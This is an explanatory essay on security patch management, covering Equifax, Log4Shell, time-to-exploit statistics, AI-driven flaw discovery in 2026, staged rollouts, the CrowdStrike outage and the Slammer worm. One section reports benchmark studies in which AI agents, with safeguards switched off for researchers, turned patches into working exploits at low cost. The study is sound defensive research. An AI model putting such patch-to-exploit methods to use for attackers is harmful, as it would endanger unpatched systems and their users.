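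Researchers have mostly worked on a different part of the problem. Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2020), in *Software Security Patch Management*, reviewed 72 studies published since 2002 and identified 14 difficulties in how people, organisations and technology interact. Half of the common difficulties had no solution aimed directly at them. The largest group of solutions, 38.9 per cent, dealt with scanning for flaws, assessing them and deciding which to fix first. Better tools of that kind might have found the Struts flaw on Equifax's portal, but they would not have established who was responsible for fixing it. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of the proposed solutions had been rigorously evaluated in industry, so a company has little evidence for choosing among them.

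### When other people bear the cost

Delay can also make financial sense for the owner. Let C be the cost of installing a patch now, including any interruption to business. Let p be the extra chance of a breach if the owner waits, L the owner's loss from such a breach, and E the loss to everyone else. An owner who considers only the company's money will patch now if

p · L > C

but patching now is worthwhile for society as a whole if

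p · (L + E) > C

Suppose patching tonight would cause an outage that costs a company $50,000, while waiting for next month's maintenance period would avoid the outage but add a 1 per cent chance of a breach. A breach would cost the company $2 million and its customers $20 million. The company's expected loss from waiting is $20,000, so it saves money by waiting, even if nobody there is careless or misinformed. The expected loss to the company and its customers together is $220,000, more than four times the cost of the outage. The company would patch tonight if it had to pay for its customers' losses, or if a better patching process cut the cost of the outage to less than $20,000.

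Credit bureaus are an extreme case because the people in their files are mostly not their customers. Lenders supply the information and businesses buy it, so a consumer who distrusts Equifax's security can't simply take the data to a competitor. The paying customers reacted mildly. GAO looked at three large federal customers: the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service. All three changed their contracts, for instance by tightening the rules on reporting future breaches, and the IRS ended one.

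Regulators could do little before a breach. As GAO described the law in 2018, the Federal Trade Commission could act against a credit bureau for poor data security but had no authority to examine bureaus routinely, so it typically had to wait for an incident. The consumer finance regulator did examine the larger bureaus, but it had no authority over the main federal rule on safeguarding customers' information. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least 575 million dollars, or about four dollars for each person affected, to settle claims by both agencies and the states. Such penalties raise L, the owner's share of the loss, but they change behaviour only if managers expect them when deciding whether to patch.

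Individual administrators also have an incentive to delay patches. An administrator whose patch brings down the payroll system can expect to be blamed, while the risk of waiting a month goes unnoticed because usually nothing happens. A manager who wants faster patching therefore has to accept that some patches will cause outages, and make clear in advance that the person who installed them won't be blamed.

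### Log4Shell and the components nobody had listed

Equifax had built the portal's system itself, so it could have found out that the system contained Struts. Organisations that buy software often cannot find out which components it contains, as became clear in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging component Log4j.

Java programs use Log4j to record events, such as failed logins. If the text being recorded contained a certain kind of reference, vulnerable versions of Log4j looked up information on another computer, which could lead the program to load and run code from there. An attacker could type such a reference into a login form as a username, and when the program recorded the failed login, the attacker's code could run on the server. Even if the website itself was safe, it might pass its records to a vulnerable program deep inside the company's network, where the reference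 could then do harm.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, examined the response to the Log4j flaw in a July 2022 report. Log4j is free, and anyone can include it in a product without telling its developers, so there was no list of customers to warn or of products that contained it. Each maker in the supply chain had to find out whether its own product was affected before it could tell its customers. The first fix was incomplete, so the developers had to release more within days, and some system owners had to start patching again just as they were finishing.

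One US cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly the yearly work of 16 full-time employees. The board found that such work had delayed other important tasks across the organisations it studied, including the repair of other flaws. An urgent patch can therefore delay less urgent ones, especially where staff lack a good inventory and must search every system by hand.

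The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. It found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had feared, and it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure. But the board cautioned that organisations did not have to report attacks that used the flaw, so nobody could say with confidence how widely attackers had exploited it.

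## How quickly attackers turn a published flaw into attacks

Anyone can download a security patch, including attackers. A patch usually leaves most of a program unchanged, so comparing the old and new versions can reveal roughly where the flaw was, even if the maker published no details. Releasing a patch therefore makes machines easier to attack until their owners install it.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction v7*, which averaged patching records from several hundred organisations, found that defenders' position relative to attackers seemed to improve when exploit code came out after the patch and to worsen when it came out before.

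### From a patch to an exploit

For years, attackers compared the old and patched versions of programs by hand. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues described a system that automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. From the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs, it produced an exploit for each, usually within a few minutes and in the fastest case in less than 30 seconds. At the time, it took about a day for 80 per cent of Windows computers to check for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues warned that the first people to receive a patch might therefore be able to attack most of the remaining machines before those machines received it.

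The paper used "exploit" loosely, to mean any input that made the unpatched program break a safety rule. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that a working exploit takes many steps and that the system automated only one of them, and only in certain cases. That was fair in 2008, but AI systems have since taken on the other steps, with mixed success.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave a team of AI agents 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. The agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a working exploit for 428 of them, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In an earlier project, 43 security specialists spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux, or about ten hours each. But the agents had plenty of help from the program's source code, the public description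 of the flaw, the patch and sometimes an existing example of an exploit.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with much less help on 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received only the compiled programs from before and after the patch, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found the patched flaw in 88 cases and broke into the program in 20. It took about two hours and $28 per case, or about $140 per successful exploit. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found almost as many flaws, 85, but broke into the program in only six cases. As Errata Security argued, making a program fail is still much easier than taking control of it.

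To see how much the patch helped, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the cases with and without the patched version. Codex exploited five programs with it and two without it. The sample is small, but the patch also reduced the average cost, which fits the idea that it helps the agent find the flaw. In another trial, the researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited with standard protections that make memory errors harder to abuse, and Codex then succeeded on only two.

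These were old flaws on test machines, and the researchers had special access to models with the safeguards switched off. The results therefore don't show how soon criminals attack real companies after a patch. But OpenAI has since released models stronger than GPT-5.6, so the 20 per cent success rate probably understates what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

### What a time to exploit of −7 days means

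Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in attacks. It is negative if the attacks came first. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* reports 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

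Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary of its latest annual report, calls the −7 days a mean and takes it to show that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. A mean can't show that by itself. Suppose that makers patch 100 flaws and attackers use seven of them. For two of the seven, the attacks begin 100 and 50 days before the patch. For the other five, they begin 2, 6, 14, 25 and 54 days after it. The mean is

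(−100 − 50 + 2 + 6 + 14 + 25 + 54) / 7 = −7 days

although attackers used five of the seven flaws only after the patch was out. The median, the middle value, is 6 days. The other 93 flaws affect neither number because nobody ever exploited them. If investigators later learned that the oldest attack had started 70 days earlier than they thought, the mean would drop to −17 days and the median would stay at 6, and nothing would have changed for anyone deciding when to patch.

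The two are easy to confuse. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a personal web page that charts Mandiant's series against repair times, says the negative values mean that the median exploited flaw was attacked before its patch was released. That would be wrong in the invented example.

CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in the 2023 data were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch existed. Because these were more than half of the sample, the median time from patch to attack cannot have been above zero. The mean was five days after the patch, so a few flaws that attackers picked up late must have pulled it up. The mean was too optimistic as a guide to the typical flaw that year, and by 2025 it may have been too pessimistic or about right. Mandiant could settle the question by publishing the median and the full spread.

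The spread of times is also more useful to an owner. Attackers first used 41 of the 138 flaws from 2023 after the patch was released. They used 12 per cent of these within a day, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. An owner who installed every patch a month after its release would have been ahead of the first known attack for about 18 of the 138 flaws, compared with 29 for patching within a week and 36 for patching within a day.

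Patching quickly still helps against a zero-day, because the first attack seldom reaches most owners. In 2012 Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, with data from 11 million computers. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure, according to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026). Mandiant's cases from 2025 follow the same pattern. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day, and Help Net Security reports that three more joined in after the patches came out in late July. An owner who patched at once was still exposed to the first two groups but had a good chance of keeping out the other three.

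Mandiant's sample is limited to exploited flaws with a reliable date, and CPO Magazine points out that companies have become better at detecting zero-days. Some of the fall since 2018 may therefore come from investigators noticing early attacks they would once have missed.

### Other clocks

Other organisations publish figures that resemble Mandiant's but measure different intervals. VulnCheck, the company that counts new CVE numbers, analyses its own list of exploited flaws in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The security company Rapid7 uses CISA's KEV catalogue. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a collection of 3,549 flaws paired with exploit code. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* (2025) looks at public demonstrations, and TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports another average.

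| Source | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days for 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest evidence of an attack | 23.43% already exploited at publication, first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7, in xm4ch1ne | Publication | Entry in the KEV catalogue | Mean of 28.5 days, down from 61.0 |
| Mayoral-Vilches | Disclosure | Exploit code | Median of 0 days for 2025, down from 771 for 2018 |
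| Tenable | Disclosure | Public demonstration | Mean of 43 days, though 56% took less than seven |
| TechRadar | Disclosure | First observed attack | Mean of 44 days, down from 745 five years earlier |

VulnCheck's figure conflicts most with the claim that attacks usually begin before the patch is released. Of all the flaws the company added to its list in those six months, more than three quarters had no known attack when their CVE entry was published. The list can include old flaws that attackers have only just started to use, whereas Mandiant's 2023 sample contains only flaws disclosed that year. Rapid7's average would fall if CISA's staff listed flaws faster, even if attackers had not changed. Tenable's average errs in the opposite direction from the invented example, because a few very late demonstrations raise it to six weeks when the typical delay is under a week.

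The steep fall in Mayoral-Vilches's figures needs two corrections. First, the figures track exploit code, much of which never leads to an attack. Second, if the data are grouped by the year each flaw appeared, recent years look faster than they are, because exploit code for some of their flaws has yet to appear. Leaving out systems that are not yet patched distorts patching times in the same way.

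Even the dates of attacks are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, collected open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the attacks began. In their first attempt, 40 per cent of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

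Only 590 of the flaws had a dated patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded cases in which a catalogue had added many old flaws at once or the order of events was unclear. In 307 of the remaining cases the patch came first, by a median of 188 days, and in 59 the evidence of exploitation came first, by a median of 7.6 days. They kept the two groups apart because a single average would mix zero-days with flaws that attackers began exploiting later. In most of the 307 cases the exploitation date again comes from a catalogue, so the 188-day median doesn't mean that owners have half a year to patch. The records indicate that both groups exist, but nobody has a good estimate of their sizes.

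### The flood of 2026

The number of newly registered flaws surged in 2026, passing 100,000 by mid-November, and the number of patches rose too. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

Many of the new discoveries have not yet led to a patch. Through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws with AI, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings by the middle of the year, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVE entries to them. In November VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine,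 2026). The ledger therefore showed fixes for about 4 per cent of the flaws in that count. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report before they can write a patch, and this delay comes before any lag in deploying it.

The European Union's new law on product security requires makers to fix flaws without delay, which Mayoral-Vilches argues commits them to an "unwinnable race". The argument is that attackers can use the same AI as defenders to build exploits, that the time before an exploit exists has shrunk to nothing, and that a product that passed every check can become easy to attack without anyone changing it. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops security AI, and proposes continuous defence by AI agents. The results on turning patches into exploits support part of this argument, because $140 is very little for an attacker who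 can reuse an exploit against thousands of machines.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, argued the opposite in October 2026, saying that discovering a flaw does not mean attackers will exploit it. The best evidence comes from VulnCheck, which knew of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws in the first half of the year. They had used one of the 126 from Glasswing. Kutscher likewise writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

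The share of flaws that attackers use stays low, perhaps because an attacker needs only one way in. A criminal group with a reliable exploit for a common server has little reason to develop a hundred others. But even if the share stays constant, the number of flaws used in attacks rises with the total. In 2025, attackers used 422 of more than 40,000 new flaws, about 1 per cent, according to VulnCheck figures reported by CyberScoop. If they use 1.4 per cent of the 100,000 registered by November 2026, that makes about 1,400. The counts for recent flaws may also rise as investigators find more attacks, and these statistics exclude flaws still waiting for a patch and a CVE number.

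Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, suggested in November 2026 that the flood of newly found flaws may have peaked. That would make sense if AI is mainly working through a stock of old mistakes that people had overlooked for years, since each can be found only once. He would be wrong if each new model finds kinds of flaws that the last one missed. The totals for 2027 should show which is happening. Either way, owners will be busy installing the patches already released.

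### Patching the flaws in use first

If attackers use about one flaw in 70, the order in which an organisation installs patches can matter more than how fast it installs them. Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, attackers are using 14 of them, and its staff can fix 100 a week. The table adds up the weeks that each of the 14 stays open, assuming each week's patches are installed at the end of that week.

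| Approach | Average wait for the 14 flaws | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a week in random order | 5.5 weeks | 77 weeks |
| 200 a week in random order | 3 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 100 a week, the 14 first | 1 week | 14 weeks |

Fixing the dangerous flaws first reduces exposure far more than doubling the staff. Even if the company can identify only eight of the 14 in advance and fixes the rest in random order, total exposure is about 41 weeks, slightly less than if it worked twice as fast.

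Defenders struggle to know which flaws to patch first. Severity scores rate how much damage a flaw could do, but many flaws with high scores are never attacked. Mayoral-Vilches finds that in the EU's vulnerability database, both severity scores and a widely used prediction score have become worse guides to which flaws attackers exploit. CyberScoop reports that some defenders have therefore turned to lists of flaws with confirmed attacks. CISA and VulnCheck each keep one, CISA's being the KEV catalogue. Bettini (2026), in *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*, announced a ranking of the 50 flaws that attackers target most routinely. VulnCheck sells information about exploits and profits if customers choose patches this way, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on whose list they use.

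A flaw is added to such a list only after attackers have used it and someone has noticed. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days, so no list could have helped the first victims. An organisation that patches only the listed flaws leaves the other 986 in the example open, and attackers may start using any of them next week. It makes more sense to patch the listed flaws first and then work through the rest, beginning with machines exposed to the internet.

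If a worm could use a flaw, owners should patch it early, even if nobody has exploited it yet. The first reports of attacks on an ordinary flaw usually leave most owners some time to respond, but a fast worm could reach nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone added the flaw to a catalogue of exploited flaws.

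## Automatic updates, staged rollouts and the risk of a bad patch

A patch can break the machine it is meant to protect. An owner who installs it on the first day can rely only on the maker's testing. Waiting a month lets the owner learn from other people's problems with the patch, but it leaves the flaw open. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to work out the best day to patch.

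### How long to wait

Let p_fail(t) be the chance that a patch with no known fault t days after its release will still turn out to be faulty, and R the cost of recovering from a faulty patch. Let p_breach(t) be the chance that someone breaks in through the open flaw by day t, B the cost of recovering from that, and A the cost of installing the patch. Under the model, the owner should patch on the first day when

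p_fail(t) · R + A ≤ p_breach(t) · B

The left side falls with time, because other users find the faults first. The right side rises as exploits spread.

To estimate p_fail, the probability that a patch is faulty, Beattie and colleagues reviewed 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch they could assess. Makers later revised or withdrew 20 of these patches (18 per cent), and three of the replacements were also faulty. Half of the warnings about the 20 patches came within 17.5 days of release, but the slowest took 500 days. New warnings became less frequent after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they recommend applying a patch either 10 or 30 days after its release.

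Those recommendations use only half of the model, because Beattie and colleagues had no usable figures for p_breach. Many victims never reported break-ins, so the researchers left each administrator to estimate p_breach locally. The 18 per cent figure probably also overstates the danger, since a maker may revise a patch that harmed very few machines. The researchers counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, though it caused a conflict only in the last two. Shostack, a co-author, adds in a mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*, that the team did not check whether some makers' faults were more severe than others'.

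The rule is also mathematically flawed, because total risk is not always lowest on the day when the two sides become equal, although the paper says it is. An owner who patches on day t has already run the risk of a break-in up to then and takes on the risk of a faulty patch, so the expected loss is the sum of the two. Waiting another day reduces that loss only if it lowers the risk of a faulty patch by more than it raises the risk of a break-in.

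Suppose that p_fail starts at 18 per cent and halves every 17.5 days, a faulty patch costs $10,000 and a break-in costs $100,000. Installation costs the same on any day, so the calculation omits it. The table gives the expected loss for three levels of danger.

| Daily rise in the chance of a break-in | Patch on day 0 | Patch on day 10 | Patch on day 30 | First day the rule says to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
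| 0.01 percentage points | $1,800 | $1,310 | $850 | 39 |
| 0.1 percentage points | $1,800 | $2,210 | $3,550 | 12 |
| 1 percentage point | $1,800 | $11,210 | $30,550 | 2 |

Following the rule in the middle row means waiting until day 12, although patching at once is cheapest. The bottom row resembles a server open to the internet with a flaw that attackers already use. Attackers now begin exploiting many such flaws before the patch is out or within days of its release, so a fixed delay of 10 or 30 days no longer makes sense there. But attackers never exploit about 99 per cent of flaws, and for an internal machine with one of those, waiting a few weeks can still be the better choice. The model's reasoning has therefore lasted better than its 10-day and 30-day figures, which rest on a failure rate that is 25 years old.

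Waiting also works only if others install the patch first. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it.

### How an automatic update travels in stages

In a staged rollout the maker decides who goes first. It sends the update to a small share of machines and widens the share if nothing breaks. The details vary, but the sequence is usually close to this:

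1. The maker tests the update and signs it with a secret key. Each device holds a matching public key and rejects any file that fails the check. Beattie and colleagues considered such checks essential for automatic patching, because without them an impostor could send malicious software to every customer. A signature proves who made the file, but the file may still be faulty.
2. The update goes to a first group, often the maker's own computers and then a small sample of customers'.
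3. These machines send back health signals, such as crash reports and failed starts. A machine that no longer starts can't send anything, so the maker has to treat silence as a warning too.
4. If the signals look normal after a waiting period, the maker widens the rollout to a larger group and waits again.
5. If they look bad, the maker halts the rollout, which protects every machine that does not yet have the update.
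6. The maker then rolls the update back, and the affected machines return to the previous version. This requires that they kept a copy and can still start and connect. Rolling back a security patch also reopens the flaw.

A staged rollout can be quick. If 1 per cent of machines get a patch today, 9 per cent tomorrow and the rest the day after, the average wait is 1.9 days. But attackers can start reverse-engineering the patch on the first day, so for a flaw already under attack the software maker may want to shorten the stages to hours.

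The size of the first group determines which defects it can reveal. If a defect breaks a share q of machines at random, the chance that at least one machine in a group of n breaks is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a patch breaks one machine in 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one machine will break in a first group of 1,000, and a 99.3 per cent chance in a group of 5,000. If the maker halts a rollout intended for 10 million machines after the group of 5,000, the patch will have broken about five machines instead of 10,000.

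The maker also has to recognise that a broken machine may be a sign of a bad update. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, and the defect crashes one more in every 1,000. Among 5,000 machines the maker then expects five crashes without the defect and ten with it. A maker who halts at ten or more will catch the defect only 54 per cent of the time and will needlessly stop about 3 per cent of sound updates. With 50,000 machines the maker expects 50 crashes without the defect and 100 with it, a difference that is hard to miss. Even with a large group, the maker will miss a defect that affects only computers with a particular printer driver if no machine in the group has that driver. The maker's own staff are a poor sample because their machines tend to be new and similar.

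Automatic updating appears to greatly shorten patch lag. In Nappa and colleagues' data, patches for Chrome, which updates itself without asking, reached half of the computers about twelve times as fast as patches for Adobe Reader. The gap may also have other causes, such as people opening a browser more often than a document reader. Automation did little for the slowest computers, which still took months to get Chrome's patches.

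### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The fastest automatic updates reach customers in minutes, even when they are faulty. On 19 July 2024 an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of the crashed devices belonged to companies that run critical services, including airlines.

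The update contained detection rules, rather than a patch, for Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for spotting attacks on a computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company distributed the program and its rules differently. New versions of Falcon went to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rules skipped these stages because they were meant to counter new kinds of attack quickly. Customers had no comparable control over the rules.

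CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that a new version of Falcon introduced in February 2024. These rules were for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs to compare, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four rules sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it.

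At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. The company's automatic checker had approved that rule because the checker was also built for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had not tried the rules on a running copy of Falcon before sending them. It relied on a stress test from March, the checker, and the success of the earlier rules.

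CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, and computers that connected later were not affected. The withdrawal did not help the others, because Falcon had already saved the file to disk. The part of Falcon that reads such files loads early during start-up to catch malicious software that also starts early. An affected computer would therefore typically crash again before it could download a correction. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials of Windows, and delete the file. Someone had to do this separately on each machine.

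By 29 July, the number of Windows machines connecting to CrowdStrike was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was more or less complete ten days after an error that had spread in little over an hour. Because of this variation, counting connected machines is a poor way to detect rarer faults, such as a defect that breaks one machine in 1,000.

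Testing the rule on a hundred computers would probably have exposed this defect within minutes, because Falcon crashed the next time it applied the rule to data passing between programs. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1 per cent of its customers' machines and waited an hour, the crash would have hit roughly 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. An hour's delay seems acceptable even for rules that are supposed to arrive quickly.

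CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these rules to one group at a time, with a waiting period between groups, and lets customers choose when and where to receive them. It also corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. That check alone would have prevented the crash. This is the company's own account, though an unflattering one. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the program's code.

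### The American outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several banks, some of Apple's services and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) broke down. Citing three anonymous sources, the *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to close security gaps found by AI had caused the outages (McAfee, 2026, *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*). Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch.

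The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the House that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes" and not a coordinated attack. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes analysts who found the official explanation plausible. Other experts said the causes were still hard to confirm, and the data scientist Vasant Dhar complained that nobody had fully explained anything. Clayton's wording doesn't contradict the *Washington Sun*, since a hasty patch is also a technical change. The details published so far only partly support the idea of a rush.

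Microsoft (2026) gives the fullest explanation of its own failure, which it attributes to a hidden Windows defect on the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Together these conditions exposed the defect, and the servers stopped responding. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), which covers the company's preliminary review, reports that a software fix for these servers was involved. Microsoft had begun rolling out the fix more than three months earlier without seeing any trouble. Neither a 30-day wait nor an ordinary staged rollout would have caught a fault that appeared only under a rare combination of loads.

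The air traffic failure followed an upgrade of old equipment. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all flights from taking off for more than four hours. Workers at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, had been replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and a new router there flooded the network with data. People disagree about why:

- The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, blamed a "bad installation" and said that a fault in the fibre line had kept the router from configuring itself, as ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports.
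- The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that the contractor L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and that monitoring of the network was inadequate. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) adds that Duffy also admitted to poor oversight and asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris.
- L3Harris itself blamed incompatible routers, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026).

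None of these accounts involves a security patch. However, Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* that the FAA halted the installation of further routers, which is the response a staged rollout calls for.

Much less is public about the other cases. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple blamed an internal update. Either problem could have come from a hurried security fix or from something else. The claim about patches on the NSA's network still depends on anonymous sources.

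The outages may also be largely unrelated. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about failing services, said the timing looked like a bit of a coincidence. Downdetector normally records slightly more than one large US outage a week, and that week it recorded four. If large outages occur independently at an average of 1.1 a week, a week with four or more will occur about once every nine months. In the previous year, two other weeks had more than four. Large outages have also become rarer since about 2022. But Downdetector counts complaints and doesn't identify causes, so its figures show only that a cluster like this can occur without a common cause.

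The outages are therefore weak evidence for patching more slowly, but the worry that rushed patching could cause outages is still reasonable. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if staff are not careful, and the number of patches to install has risen steeply this year.

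### Deadlines for owners and duties for makers

Governments have mostly pushed for faster patching. The US directive of June 2026, which sets a three-day limit for the most dangerous flaws, also sets deadlines of 14 and 60 days for less urgent ones, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies had 180 days to adopt the new deadlines. That period ends on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules.

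On Tuesday 27 October, CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that attackers were already exploiting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, notes that it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded. With a deadline of two or three days, an agency can still patch a small group of machines on the first day and the rest on the second, provided it can install patches automatically and knows where the software is.

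It is too early to measure the effect of the new deadlines. The previous directive also set deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue, but an agency that met one might have patched by then anyway. Verizon's low figures for KEV flaws don't measure the deadlines' effect either, because the deadlines bind only federal agencies. A fair test would compare patching of the same flaws by federal agencies and by similar organisations outside government, before and after CISA listed them.

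The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main duty on makers instead. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to provide security updates without delay, normally free of charge, for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, makers must deliver security updates separately from new features, which gives owners one less reason to refuse them. Where automatic security updates suit the product, makers must turn them on by default but let users postpone them or turn them off. The preamble makes an exception for critical and industrial settings, where an unexpected update could interrupt operations.

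Under the law's original timetable, makers' duty to report exploited flaws within 24 hours began on 11 September 2026, and their duty to provide updates begins on 11 December 2027. The update duty covers older products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Most cameras and routers already in use that cannot receive updates will therefore remain unable to do so until their owners replace them.

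## How the Slammer worm spread across the world in ten minutes

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Even the strictest patching deadlines now give owners two or three days. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database program SQL Server and in MSDE, a smaller edition that other companies could build into their own products. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, in July 2002. Dacey (2003), of GAO, told Congress in *Information Security* that the worm had reportedly infected some of Microsoft's own systems.

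According to *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the whole worm was 376 bytes long, less than a short paragraph of text. It therefore fitted into one packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. An unpatched server that received the packet ran the program and immediately began sending copies to random addresses. Much of the code came from a previously published exploit. The researchers did not find the worm's author or the first infected machine.

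### The growth equation

A few months before the outbreak, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had described the spread of worms with an equation long used for epidemics:

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, and da/dt is how fast that share grows. K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per second at the start, when almost none are infected. Growth is proportional to a because every infected machine scans for more. It is also proportional to 1 − a because a scan that reaches an already infected machine adds no new infection.

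For a worm that picks addresses at random,

K = s · V / 2^32

A scan is one attempt to reach a machine at one address. The internet's standard numbering system has 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. If 75,000 machines are vulnerable, a scan of a random address has about a one in 57,000 chance of reaching one of them. An infected machine that sends 4,000 scans a second therefore finds a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds.

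The solution of the equation is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

T is when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Long before T, the number of infected machines doubles at intervals of ln 2 / K, or about 0.693/K. The curve is steepest around T, then flattens because few vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

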